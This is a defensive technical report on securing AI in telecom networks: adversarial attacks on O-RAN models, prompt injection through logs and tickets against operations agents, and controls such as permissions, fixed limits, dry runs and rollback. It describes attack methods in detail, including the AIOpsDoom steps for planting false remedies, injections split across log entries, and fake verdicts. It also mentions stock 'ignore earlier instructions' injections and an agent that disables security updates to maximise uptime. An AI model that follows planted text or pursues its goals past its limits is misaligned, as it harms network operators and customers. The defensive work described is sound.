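The radius limits the total length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. For the xApp that reads 60 values, a radius of 0.46 covers a change of 0.46 to one value or about 0.06 to all of them. The attack by Chiejina and colleagues could change every value by 0.1, a length of 0.77, which the certificate would not cover.

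The gap is far wider for a spectrogram with 128 by 128 points. The same radius allows every point to change by only 0.0036, while altering each by 0.1 gives a change of length 12.8.

This measure also treats all values alike, although attackers can change some much more easily than others. Suppose the xApp rescales signal quality from a range of 0 to 30 decibels to a range of 0 to 1. A phone that reports 5 decibels instead of 25 changes one value by 0.67, which is outside the radius. Smaller changes can also add up. If the phone shifts the same measurement by 0.2 in all 15 periods, the length is again 0.77. The certificate does protect against tiny changes to base-station counters that the phone's owner cannot alter, and against impossible inputs such as a fraction of an alarm.

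To reduce this mismatch, an operator can first list which measurements each attacker could change and by how much. Developers can then add more noise to values that phones report and less to values that the base station measures and signs. This would certify the model against larger changes to the values a phone's owner can alter. It would also make the model less precise about phone reports, so developers would need to check that it still steers traffic well. For radio signals, *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) similarly points out that standard smoothing ignores the specific features of the task.

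### Fitting a defence into the control loop

Even without a defence, neither loop in Chiejina and colleagues' experiment would have met the 10-millisecond deadline for the fastest near-real-time control. The table assumes a model like the measurement version in that experiment.

| Defence | Attack covered | Accuracy lost without an attack | Computing cost | Fit with 10 ms to 1 s | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
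| Adversarial training | Changes similar to those used in training | Often some; depends on the limit ε | High in training, none added live | Good throughout | Moderate: O-RAN tests show that it raises the attacker's cost but can fail |
| Distillation | Small changes calculated from the model's gradients | Probably small | Two training runs, none added live | Good throughout | Weak: a later attack largely overcame the early success |
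| Autoencoder | Changes that break normal patterns | Some, if it removes useful detail | Extra training and one extra run live | Probably good, but needs timing | Weak: the O-RAN test used random noise |
| Cross-checks | False values that contradict another source | Some genuine reports rejected | Low for simple comparisons | Good for simple comparisons | Mostly reasoning; depends on separate sources |
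| Ensemble | Changes that mislead only a minority of models | Usually little | One run per model | Good for a few small models | Untested in the O-RAN attack studies |
| Randomised smoothing | Any change within the certified radius | Grows with the noise | Tens or hundreds of runs | Poor near 10 ms, possible near 1 s | Strong mathematics, but little evidence for xApps |

Adversarial training and cross-checks are a sensible first combination for a fast xApp. Adversarial training forces an attacker to make larger changes, which cross-checks are more likely to catch, and the two defences together add little delay. An adaptive evaluation should test them together, because an attacker may find a change that gets past both.

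The input chosen at the design stage also determines which defences an operator can add later. With spectrograms, the loop had about 450 milliseconds left before the 1-second limit, enough for ten more runs of the model. With measurements, it had about 940 milliseconds left, enough for roughly 400 more runs.

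## How text in logs and tickets misleads language-model agents

An attacker can mislead a language-model agent in an operations centre simply by writing text that it will read, whereas misleading a predictive model requires finding numbers that change its score.

Suppose a phone's owner types in an access point name, the setting a phone uses to request a data connection, and the 5G core doesn't recognise it. The core rejects the request and logs what the owner typed, which may be a misspelt name or a sentence meant for whatever reads the log. A program that counts rejected requests treats both as strings of characters, but a language model responds to what the sentence means.

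### No firm line between evidence and instruction

Before a language model runs, software joins the operator's instructions, the current task and the retrieved log entries into one sequence of tokens. The model processes all of them with the same parameters. Labels can mark where the log begins and ends, but these are tokens too, and an attacker can write similar ones.

Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above text from users, tools and documents. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) points out that this training affects which instructions a model tends to follow but doesn't create a built-in separation between instructions and data. An agent may therefore ignore planted text many times and then follow a slightly different version.

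SQL injection is a similar problem for databases. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, and NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls them "inherently confusable".

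Planted text can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. The text can contain a false statement about the cause of a fault, which an agent whose task is to find causes may accept. Telling the agent to ignore commands in logs does little to prevent this, because the statement isn't a command.

### How outsiders get text into the records

Programs usually log the input that caused a failure, because engineers need it to find the fault. Anyone who can cause an error can therefore often write part of the error message, as *LogJack* (2026) explains for cloud systems. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists fields that an outsider can fill without a password, including the username in a failed login, a requested web address, a domain name lookup and the text a browser sends to identify itself.

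Customers' equipment also supplies text. A laptop or home router can send its own name when it requests a network address, and its owner can choose that name. Trouble tickets let outsiders enter the most text, since a customer can write several paragraphs. Staff may then copy a customer's words into a chat message or an internal procedure, where the text looks as if a colleague wrote it.

The effect of misleading text in logs and tickets depends on what the agent does. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's 2026 conference poster on security operations centres, lists hidden attacks, investigations of false leads, agents that cannot reach a conclusion, and tool calls that the attacker chose.

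### A false remedy in the telemetry

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested agents that diagnose faults from telemetry. AIOps is the industry's name for AI in IT operations. The final version of the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The researchers assumed an attacker who has no password and doesn't know which model the agent uses or which inputs the system logs. They automated the attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom, which takes these steps:

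1. It scans the target's public interface to find out what software the target runs and what requests it accepts.
2. It generates a short text with two parts, a plausible but false cause for a fault and a remedy that would weaken the system.
3. It sends many faulty requests with this text in the fields it can change, so that some error records contain the text.
4. The errors set off an alert, and the agent begins its investigation.
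5. The agent reads the records and proposes the attacker's remedy. If the operator or another agent applies it, the attacker can exploit the new weakness.

In one example, the tool sent 120 requests to a social networking application and produced 29 records containing the planted text. The text gave an outdated server as the cause of missing web pages and recommended installing an upgrade from a software source the attacker controlled. The agent checked several measurements, then read the server's log and accepted this explanation. It also added the server's exact version number, which the attacker hadn't supplied, so an engineer reviewing the report would have seen a correct detail supporting a false diagnosis.

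The researchers tested two agents, ReAct and Flash, on three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for such agents. Flash adds supervision of the agent's work and can take past failures into account. The researchers ran each agent on two OpenAI models and tried three harmful remedies. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90 per cent of the 180 trials.

| What varied | Attack success |
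|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful remedy | Return to a vulnerable software version 93%, add a malicious software source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

The hotel application was the hardest target because the attacker could only get text into records of requested web addresses. Converting the text into a web address garbled it, and the agent often ignored it. GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to detect that repair advice did not belong in an error message. Newer models may do better, but even GPT-4.1 with Flash, the more cautious agent, accepted the false remedy in 82 per cent of trials.

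The researchers counted an attack as successful when the agent's proposed remedy matched the attacker's. Another language model, o4-mini, compared the remedies. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, its error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Whether the network would apply the remedy depends on the agent's permissions and on who has to approve the change.

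The attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 trials against Flash with GPT-4.1 when the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead of responding to an alert.

None of the three applications is a telecom network. The results are most relevant to an operator's customer portal, which probably logs errors in much the same way as these applications. Radio equipment reports mainly numbers and fixed codes, so an attacker has less room to insert text.

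### Why direct commands failed

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard prompt injections, such as telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. They delivered these through the same log fields and asked for the same kind of harmful change. They used the social network, GPT-4o and ReAct, the easiest combination for the attacker, and switched off the model's external safeguards. None of the injections worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6 per cent of trials, ignored it in 42.9 per cent, and ran out of steps in the rest.

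Instead of using a direct command to make the agent abandon its task, the attacker offers a false remedy that gives it an easy way to finish. The researchers call their method adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of some AI systems to find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the intended work.

Programs designed to detect prompt injection also missed most of the false remedies. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none, and a research tool called DataSentinel caught 15 per cent. None of the three flagged clean text by mistake. They checked each line of telemetry separately, and a line that recommends a software upgrade looks like ordinary technical advice. An operator that tests its agent only with direct commands could easily mistake it for safe.

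### How AIOpsShield replaces untrusted text

The defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, AIOpsShield, does not try to recognise malicious wording. It finds out which fields outsiders can fill and hides the contents of those fields from the agent. The operator prepares it before the agent goes into service:

1. A crawler lists the pages and functions that outsiders can reach, and staff add any it has missed.
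2. Software sends requests with a unique marker in every field that an outsider could change.
3. It then searches all the logs, measurements and traces for the marker, including copies that the system has stored in a different encoding. A field that contains the marker is open to outsiders.
4. For each affected type of record, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed wording from the variable parts. Software tests the template and sends it back for correction if it fails. Records that already have a strict structure don't need the language model for this.
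5. The template gives each variable part a label, such as "username", and marks the ones that outsiders control as untrusted.

AIOpsShield intercepts telemetry on its way to the agent and compares each record with the templates. It replaces every untrusted value with a label and a number, so a record of a failed login might contain "User#12" instead of whatever the outsider typed. The same value always gets the same number, so the agent can still tell whether one user failed 50 times or 50 users failed once each. Engineers keep access to the original record.

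The preparation produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel application. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. However, AIOpsShield had searched for open fields with the same crawler and request generator as the attack, so the attack was unlikely to reach a field the defence had missed. An attacker with a better search tool might find one. The researchers reply that the defender has the advantage because the defender can read the application's source code and add fields by hand.

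To measure how AIOpsShield affects ordinary diagnosis, the researchers gave Flash with GPT-4.1 twelve tasks, three times each, without any attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts without the defence and in 17 of 36 with it. RSAC, whose laboratory developed the defence, acknowledges that it isn't obvious that agents can work without user-supplied text, and presents this comparison as the test of that assumption. But the agent failed five of the twelve tasks every time, with or without the defence, so those tasks could not have revealed any harm from it. All twelve tasks also came from just two faults, an unregistered database user and a wrong port number, and a customer's words would not have helped to explain either.

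AIOpsShield does not protect against an attacker who has poisoned the agent's tools or other sources of information, or compromised a supplier. It can also fail on records that have no regular structure. A software update may change the wording of error messages, so an operator would need to repeat the preparation after each release. An attacker can also raise the real error count, for example by sending 100 failed requests in a minute. Hiding the text does not remove that misleading count, which resembles the false measurements used to attack predictive models.

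### Planted text in network security logs

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues described a slower attack, which they call passive prompt injection, in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (July 2026). The planted text stays in the logs until an analyst asks a language model about them. Their test data had 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained an attack. They tried to make three production models hide malicious activity, raise false alarms, reveal information or produce output chosen by the attacker.

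Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average and 88.2 per cent at most. The researchers also split the planted text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would find only harmless fragments. The model read the entries together, and the split attack succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time.

The researchers then combined three mitigations. Input filtering screens the logs before the model reads them, prompt hardening strengthens the model's instructions, and output validation checks its answer. Together these reduced successful attacks by 90.4 per cent, but 8.4 per cent of attacks still succeeded. The mitigations were measured together, so an operator can't use this result to decide which to adopt first. An attacker who can keep trying may still get through, although a filter that stops one text will often stop similar ones.

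Pandey and Bhujang did more to separate the effects of some defences. In each test, they gave GPT-4o mini 200 artificial logs, 120 of them malicious, and asked it to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. Some of the planted texts were written as if by an administrator. Others contained a fake end of the log followed by a finished verdict. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

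| Defence | Administrator claim, classification | Imitated verdict, summary | Average over all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Labelled fields and a warning | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| The same, plus a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Labelled fields and a warning, plus a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages look reassuring partly because they include two types of attack that rarely or never worked. A real attacker would choose a type that works. Restricting the model's answers gave the best average result, but it did worse than labels alone against text posing as an administrator. The restriction applies only after the planted text has influenced the model.

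Summaries were especially vulnerable. With no defence, when a log contained an imitated verdict, 96 per cent of the model's summaries repeated the verdict as true, left out the attack or played it down. None of these summaries explicitly labelled the log benign, so software that checks for a "benign" label would have missed them all. The study used one small model and artificial logs, so its percentages may not carry over to an operator's system.

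### What the TelecomGPT exercise can support

At the 2025 MWC trade fair in Barcelona, the mobile industry association GSMA invited people to mislead TelecomGPT, a language model for telecom from Khalifa University. Bariah reports in *Building Trust in Telecom AI* that about 40 people took part, including developers, regulators and telecom executives. The exercise used 25 prompts designed to make the model agree with false statements, such as that 6G was already in commercial use. Participants often succeeded when they used real technical terms or claimed to be the model's developer.

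GSMA published each category's share of successful attacks. Frequencies accounted for 19.4 per cent, history for 20.5, performance claims for 13.3, false authority for 2.5 and "other" for 43.5. These shares are not success rates, and without the number of attempts in each category, nobody can tell whether false authority was a weak method or one that few people tried. The article describes false authority as powerful despite its small share.

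Participants also typed their prompts directly into the model, with no logs, tickets or tools involved, so the exercise provides no evidence about how often an agent would act on planted text. It does show that a model built for telecom can accept a plausible but false technical claim. The false remedies in error messages relied on the same weakness.

*Cybersecurity Awareness Month*, a later GSMA article by Bariah, recommends checking such claims against trusted databases of standards and spectrum assignments. This would catch a false statement about a frequency band, but not one about why a particular server failed, because no reference database contains that information.

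### Filtering, sanitising and separating

In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on network operations tasks. They planted text in tickets, alerts, logs, chat messages and internal procedures, and gave 80 such cases to each of three small open models. Without a defence, the models chose an unsafe action 82.5 per cent of the time. A safety instruction reduced this to 25.6 per cent, repeating the warning after the planted text to 21.7 per cent, and marking the start and end of the untrusted text to 18.3 per cent.

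The models behind this average differed widely. With marked text, Llama3.1-8B chose an unsafe action in 1.25 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 48.75 per cent, so an operator that changes its model has to test the defence again. Believable texts, such as a false approval from a manager, succeeded 28.3 per cent of the time even when marked, compared with 8.3 per cent for crude commands.

In another test, the researchers asked the same model a second time whether the proposed action was safe, without showing it the ticket or log that contained the planted text. Unsafe actions fell to 10 per cent. During this second check, the model had no reliable record of what the operator had approved. A fixed rule that checked actions against such a record blocked all the unsafe ones.

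*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) separates the fields in cloud log records that the cloud provider generated from those that a client supplied. Before the model reads a client's field, software limits its length, neutralises special characters and marks it as data. The software that links related events never uses the client's raw text.

An operator can separate the two more strictly with a second model that has no tools. This model reads the customer's ticket and returns a fault type, an area and a start time, each in a fixed format. The agent that can change the network receives only those three values. Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that planted text could still make the second model return the wrong fault type. But an instruction to install software from a certain source could not reach the agent, because the fixed format has no place for it.

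| Approach | What it stops | What it leaves open | Effect on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Text that resembles known attacks | Plausible false explanations, and text split among entries | Small, unless it blocks genuine messages |
| Field sanitisation | Any text in a field that the operator has identified | Missed fields, irregular records and poisoned tools | Removes details that an outsider supplied |
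| Marking untrusted text | Many crude commands | Believable claims, to an extent that depends on the model | Keeps all the text |
| Separate model with fixed answers | Instructions that don't fit the permitted answers | Wrong answers in the right format | Loses whatever the format has no place for |

Sanitisation looks like the best choice for machine-generated logs, where outsiders supply a small part of each record. In tickets, replacing the customer's description with "Ticket#12" would leave the agent nothing to diagnose, so a separate model limited to fixed answers suits them better. Designers can add filters to either with little overhead, but the NCSC advises them to rely more on fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do than on keeping malicious text out.

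### When the untrusted text is the evidence

Sanitisation can remove details the agent needs to diagnose a fault, such as the spelling of the rejected access point name. Suppose 40 customers have typed "internt" instead of "internet" because of a misprint in a setup leaflet. After sanitisation, the agent reads that the core rejected "Name#17" 40 times. It can tell that the customers all used the same name, but not that the name is missing a letter, so it may look for a fault in the core.

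In security logs, it is harder to hide planted text from an agent without also hiding evidence of an attack. The web address in a malicious request may contain the database command that reveals the attack, and the attacker Pandey and Bhujang describe can put text meant to mislead the agent in the same address. If the agent receives only the placeholder "Address#9", the planted text can't mislead it, but the agent can't recognise the attack either.

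Ordinary software can recover some of this information by examining the raw text and passing on selected facts. For the mistyped name, it could report "unknown name, one letter different from a valid name". For the web address, it could report the length, any unusual characters and whether the address matches a known attack pattern. The software should choose from prepared phrases and never copy the outsider's words.

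Engineers have to decide in advance which facts the software reports, so this approach works best for faults they have met before. If a server crashes because a new type of router has an unexpected character in its name, and the software reports only the name's length, the agent will miss the cause. The agent should then be able to leave the fault unresolved and refer it to an engineer, who can read the name in the original record.

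## Limiting, monitoring and reversing what the model does in the live network

Protecting training data, model files and measurements stops only some attacks, as does cleaning up the text an agent reads. An operator should therefore assume that someone will eventually mislead a model in live operation, and aim to limit the damage, notice it early and undo it.

In a hypothetical network, a language-model agent saves energy by switching off radio cells at night. One site has a coverage cell, which can carry 100 megabits per second (Mbps), and two capacity cells, A and B. At 1 a.m. the recorded traffic is 30 Mbps on the coverage cell, 20 on A and 25 on B. The agent proposes switching off A and B, which would move their traffic to the coverage cell and bring its load to 75 Mbps. But a hostile xApp has altered the record for B, and B is carrying 60 Mbps. The coverage cell's load would actually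 be 110 Mbps, which is more than it can handle.

*ONDT* (2026) describes a digital twin, a software copy of a radio network for trying out control applications. In one trial, an rApp that switched off capacity cells cut energy use by about 35 per cent on average, but the share of throughput outages rose by 3 to 4 percentage points.

### The agent's identity and permissions

The network first has to establish which agent sent the request. Giving an agent an employee's account is the quickest way to set it up, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that shared credentials make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, gives the example of insurance companies whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the logs show the adjusters making the decisions. If the energy agent used an engineer's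 account, an investigator could not tell whether the engineer, the agent or a thief had switched off cell B.

NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying them to the person or system that operates it. Deutsche Telekom similarly argues that companies should define access rights for agents as consistently as they do for employees. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, adds a registry of approved agents and has the network refuse any agent or key that isn't in it.

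An agent often acts on someone else's authority. Suppose the engineer responsible for the northern district starts the energy agent for the night. The agent receives a token that lists the agent, the engineer, the district and the permitted action (switching capacity cells), and expires at 5 a.m. The network accepts a command only if both the agent and the engineer have the right to give it. This prevents the confused deputy problem, in which a person with few permissions uses a program with many to do something they aren't permitted to do. For example, a customer service employee could not use the agent to switch off a cell.

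The standards for this are unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, asks how to handle authority that an agent exercises on behalf of a person, and how to link the agent's actions to that person's approval. It also asks how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. Least privilege is easy to apply to the energy agent, because its useful actions fit on a short list, but much harder to apply to an agent that repairs unfamiliar faults. The proposed project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help an operator deal with customers' agents.

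The network should check permissions for every command. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who uses a compromised component to exploit an agent that still relies on permissions checked at start-up. Short-lived tokens reduce this risk, and NIST recommends protocols that make the sender prove possession of a key, so that a stolen token is useless without the key.

These checks would stop a ticket-reading agent from switching off cells. They would also stop the energy agent from deleting security logs, even if it read planted instructions to do so. They would not stop the shutdown of A and B, because the request comes from the genuine agent and is for an action it is allowed to take.

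### Limits that the model cannot change

Ordinary software between the agent and the network can apply fixed rules to each proposal. For the energy agent, these might be:

- The coverage cell always stays on.
- Only one cell per site may change in any ten minutes.
- The predicted load on the coverage cell must not exceed 80 Mbps.
- The agent may switch off cells at no more than 20 sites in a region in any ten minutes.

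Such rules work whether the agent is wrong because of an attack, a software bug or an ordinary mistake. They also guard against an agent that follows its goal too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told only to save energy could do so by switching off every cell.

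*Agentic Open RAN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radio controller that limits what a language model can change. Its energy xApp proposes switching off a cell when the radio capacity in use, the data scheduled, the number of phones and the rate of arriving handovers have all stayed low for a set time. It proposes switching the cell back on when phones or traffic return, or when nearby cells become busy. The language model can adjust these thresholds within fixed ranges, but it cannot change the hard limits, which include a minimum number of active cells, a waiting time between changes and a cap on the total number of changes. If the model takes too long to respond, a simple formula sets the values instead.

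However, the published procedure has the xApp propose a shutdown if the cell is idle or if the language model recommends it, so a misled model can cause it to propose switching off a busy cell, and only the hard limits can block that proposal. Requiring both conditions would be safer. Li and colleagues tested the controller on nine simulated cells with 20 phones. The phones with the worst service gained throughput, but the researchers did not report how much energy the controller saved or test it against an attacker.

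TelecomTV reports that the winning team at TM Forum's October 2026 hackathon in Dallas showed a system that stops autonomous operations when they exceed preset limits and passes the decision to a person. The telecom environment there was also simulated.

The proposal to switch off A and B breaks one of the four rules because it changes two cells at once. The agent can get around this rule by proposing the two changes ten minutes apart. The predicted load of 75 Mbps is within the limit because the prediction uses the false figure for B.

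### Dry runs

A dry run calculates what a change would do without making it. If it uses the same altered record as the agent, it also predicts 75 Mbps and approves the shutdown. If it uses the 5G core's count of traffic to the site, it predicts 110 Mbps and rejects the shutdown. A dry run is therefore most useful to an operator when it takes its data from a different source than the agent does.

A digital twin can make the dry run more realistic, but it may gradually stop matching the real network. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) proposes comparing the twin's measurements with live ones. When the difference is too large, the controller makes smaller changes, applies stricter limits and relies only on live observations.

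### When a person should approve the change

A person who reviews the model's proposed action may know things that aren't in the data, such as that a festival near the site ends at 2 a.m. Approval also makes someone responsible for the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want human approval before any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions these are, because an agent that decides this itself could be misled into skipping approval. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which might include switching off a capacity cell on a quiet night but not the only cell that covers a village.

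In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN*, Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested human approval of a language model's proposed changes to a real 5G network in a laboratory. A robot dog connected over 5G walked between two cells, and badly chosen settings made it switch back and forth between them. The model could read logs and settings only through restricted tools, in at most five rounds. It found repeated handovers triggered by signal differences of less than 1 decibel and proposed raising two thresholds from 2 to 4 decibels and the waiting time from 100 to 320 milliseconds. Separate software made the change after the operator approved it.

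The operator could see the evidence for each step, which is more useful than a request for approval alone. But the researchers had introduced the fault themselves, and a single correct proposal can't show whether an operator would notice a wrong one. In the energy example, a person who sees 25 Mbps for cell B would probably approve the shutdown too.

The arguments for letting the model act without approval are speed and the number of decisions. Suppose an operator has 2,000 sites with two capacity cells each. Approving each shutdown would mean 4,000 decisions a night, which at 30 seconds each would take one person 33 hours. A near-real-time xApp can't wait for even one such decision. People also stop reading requests that come too often. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks that send login prompts to a user's phone until the user accepts one.

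TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust* describes a compromise in which people approve procedures in advance, agents carry them out, and a log links every exchange to an agent. NIST mentions similar pre-approved "flight plans". For the energy agent, an engineer could approve a weekly plan listing the sites, hours and limits. Shutdowns within the plan would then need no further approval. Changing the limits or adding a site would need a person's approval, and anything that could remove coverage from an area might need approval from two people.

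Switching a cell back on should always be automatic. A mistaken restart wastes some electricity, while waiting for approval could leave customers without service.

### Limited rollout and automatic rollback

Suppose the false figure for B has passed every check so far. The one-cell rule makes the agent start with either A or B. If it starts with B, the predicted load on the coverage cell is 55 Mbps, but the measured load is 90 Mbps. The cell can still carry this load, so customers hardly notice, but the 35 Mbps gap shows that something is wrong. A rule that restarts the cell when the load differs from the prediction by more than 15 Mbps for two minutes would catch the error in time.

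If the agent switches off A first, the coverage cell carries 50 Mbps, as predicted. Ten minutes later the agent switches off B, and the coverage cell is overloaded. Detecting the problem takes two minutes, and if restarting B takes three, customers have about five minutes of poor service. If the attacker has altered records at 500 sites, the regional limit keeps the first overload to 20 of them, and the software can cancel the remaining shutdowns.

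The software that performs the rollback needs its own credentials and should not depend on the agent. It also needs measurements that the attacker can't alter. The rApp in *ONDT* uses a model's prediction to switch a cell off but measured throughput to switch it back on, so a bad prediction alone can't keep a cell off. But both kinds of measurement reach the rApp through the same xApp, and an attacker who controlled that xApp could also hide the drop in throughput.

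The rollback threshold is also a compromise. If normal energy saving raises outages by 3 to 4 percentage points, a rollback at 2 points would switch the cells back on every night. A threshold of 6 points would let the system work, but an attacker could then cause a little extra harm unnoticed. A rollback also can't undo harm that happened before the cell was restored, such as a failed emergency call.

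| Check | Error it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A command from a program posing as the energy agent | A command from the genuine agent after someone has misled it |
| Permission | An attempt to delete logs because of planted text | A permitted action at the wrong time |
| Fixed limits | Switching off a coverage cell, or 500 sites at once | Harm that stays within the limits |
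| Dry run | A shutdown that would overload the coverage cell | False data that the dry run also uses |
| Human approval | A shutdown just before a festival ends | Convincing false evidence, or approval out of habit |
| Rollout, measurement and rollback | The shutdown based on the false figure for B | Brief or small effects, and falsified measurements of the result |

### The Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom proof of concept

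In June 2026, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom demonstrated several of these checks on changes to the rules for who may access network systems. The demonstration was a TM Forum Catalyst, a project that several companies build together. Operators have to turn laws and customer contracts into access rules, which can take an engineer several weeks, according to the industry publication TelcoTitans. In the project, a language-model agent reads the legal text and proposes rules. A separate identity layer enforces the rules on every request, whether from a person or an agent.

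The project used four safeguards:

1. A dry run simulates the new rule and logs the result without applying it.
2. A person approves high-risk changes to identities or roles.
3. A controlled rollout enforces the rule gradually.
4. Negative testing feeds the system conflicting or incomplete data to expose weaknesses.

The team showed three cases, starting with ordinary access by job role for comparison. In the second, a data protection rule allowed only users in the EU to monitor sensitive German network data, and the identity layer blocked other users even if their role had given them access before. In the third, the agent classified certain configuration actions as critical under German rules against sabotage, and the identity layer restricted them to a closed group. TM Forum's *If you can't prove it, you can't sell it* explains that each decision leaves a record of the identity, role, permission,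 target, outcome and the policy behind it. An engineer whose request is denied can therefore find out which rule applied.

Before the demonstration, Vodafone's Steffen Krippner told Mobile Europe that the aim was to cut the time from weeks to hours. Afterwards, he said the agent could finish within a day work that had taken an engineer several weeks, and the team claimed a reduction of more than 90 per cent. Both claims come from the project itself, and they are consistent with each other, since going from three working weeks to one day would be a 93 per cent reduction.

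None of the three accounts reports how often the agent misread a legal text, how many errors each safeguard caught, or whether anyone attacked the system. Outsiders write parts of the contracts, so planted text is a realistic threat. Rules that are too loose also deserve a separate test. If the agent read "EU-based" as "German-based", the dry run would show engineers in France losing access. But if it overlooked the rule entirely, nobody's access would change, so a reviewer would have to notice that the rule was missing.

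TelcoTitans reports that Vodafone plans to go from the demonstration to a full project without the usual pilot. It would have to measure the error rate during the project, when mistakes can affect real access rights. However, the design limits the damage because the agent cannot apply a rule itself.

### Monitoring inputs, outputs and effects

An operator can monitor a model's inputs, its outputs and its effects on the network. The inputs may look wrong, as when the recorded load on cell B falls from 60 to 25 Mbps in a minute while the number of connected phones stays the same. The outputs may change, as when the agent suddenly proposes twice as many shutdowns as on other nights. The effects appear as dropped calls, slow connections or complaints. Monitoring effects is slower, but it can catch attacks that monitoring inputs and outputs would miss.

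The operator of a language-model agent also needs to monitor the tools the agent calls, the documents it retrieves and what it stores in memory. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using several independent monitoring systems and preventing agents from writing to the logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase its traces. Guy Lupo of TM Forum told TelecomTV that operators must also be able to reconstruct a decision, which a simple list of events may not allow. To reconstruct the shutdown of B, the operator needs to keep the measurements the agent received, the model version, the approval and the resulting command.

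Unusual performance can be a sign of compromise, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out, but drift can also cause it. If the agent's load forecasts for one district are 2 per cent too low in June, 5 per cent in July and 9 per cent in August, the cause could be a new housing estate or an attacker working gradually.

Running the model on an older, protected test set helps separate the possible causes. If its accuracy on those records has fallen, the model itself has changed, perhaps through bad retraining or a replaced file. If it does as well as before, the cause is more likely in the live data. The operator can then compare that data with an independent source, such as the core's traffic counts. If both show rising traffic, customers have probably changed their habits. If only the controller's records have changed, someone may have altered them, although a faulty counter could produce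 the same change.

When a change began and which cells it affects can also help identify its cause. A change that began on the day the operator installed a new xApp is worth investigating, and so is one that affects only cells managed by the same software. Neither test is conclusive, because an attacker can generate real traffic or wait for a busy week. While the cause is unclear, the operator can tighten the agent's limits and stop retraining. Both steps are sensible whatever the cause.

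### Too many false alarms

A detector that looks accurate can still produce more alarms than staff can handle. An xApp that makes 10 decisions a second makes 864,000 a day. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal decisions, it raises 8,640 false alarms a day. Spending two minutes checking each one would take 288 hours, the work of 36 people on eight-hour shifts.

Real attacks are easily lost among false alarms. If an attacker alters 100 decisions in a day and the detector catches 95, only about 1.1 per cent of that day's alarms are real. To limit false alarms to ten a day, the detector could wrongly flag only one normal decision in 86,400.

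One solution is to alert staff only after three suspicious decisions in a row. If false alarms were independent, they would trigger this alert less than once a day (0.01³ × 864,000 = 0.86). The true number would be higher because false alarms come in groups. For example, a crowded stadium can make hundreds of consecutive decisions look strange. The rule also misses an attacker who alters only every third decision.

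The response can also depend on the detector's confidence. After a single alarm, the xApp could leave a phone in its current cell instead of following the model, which does little harm even if it happens 8,640 times a day. Many alarms at one site could trigger a rollback there, and staff would investigate only when alarms from several sites or separate sources coincide. Shutting down the whole model after one alarm would let an attacker disable it at will by sending odd inputs.

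### Recovering from an attack

If monitoring shows that someone has probably compromised the energy agent, the operator can recover in six steps:

1. **Isolate the agent.** Revoke its credentials and block its commands, but keep its memory, logs and model file as evidence.
2. **Switch to fixed rules.** Restart the cells that the agent switched off, since revoking its credentials leaves them off. Then keep all the cells on, or follow a simple timetable.
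3. **Restore a known good version.** Recover the model, its settings and its data from before the attack, and keep them off the live network for now.
4. **Investigate.** Find out how the attacker got in, which records changed and which other models used them.
5. **Retrain.** Use only data that has passed the investigation.
6. **Retest.** Repeat the attack as well as the normal tests, then return the agent to a few sites first.

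The first two steps should take minutes and need preparation. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of an Australian government standard, calls for kill switches and a way to return to the last known safe state. An operator could test the fallback by using it for one night a month. Keeping all the cells on uses the energy the agent would have saved, but it doesn't depend on measurements that may be false.

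The right fallback depends on why the agent has stopped. In *Agentic AI-RAN*, the fast controller keeps following the last validated plan if the language model doesn't respond. This makes sense during an outage, but after an attack that plan may have come from the attacker, so the operator needs a fallback that the agent has never been able to change.

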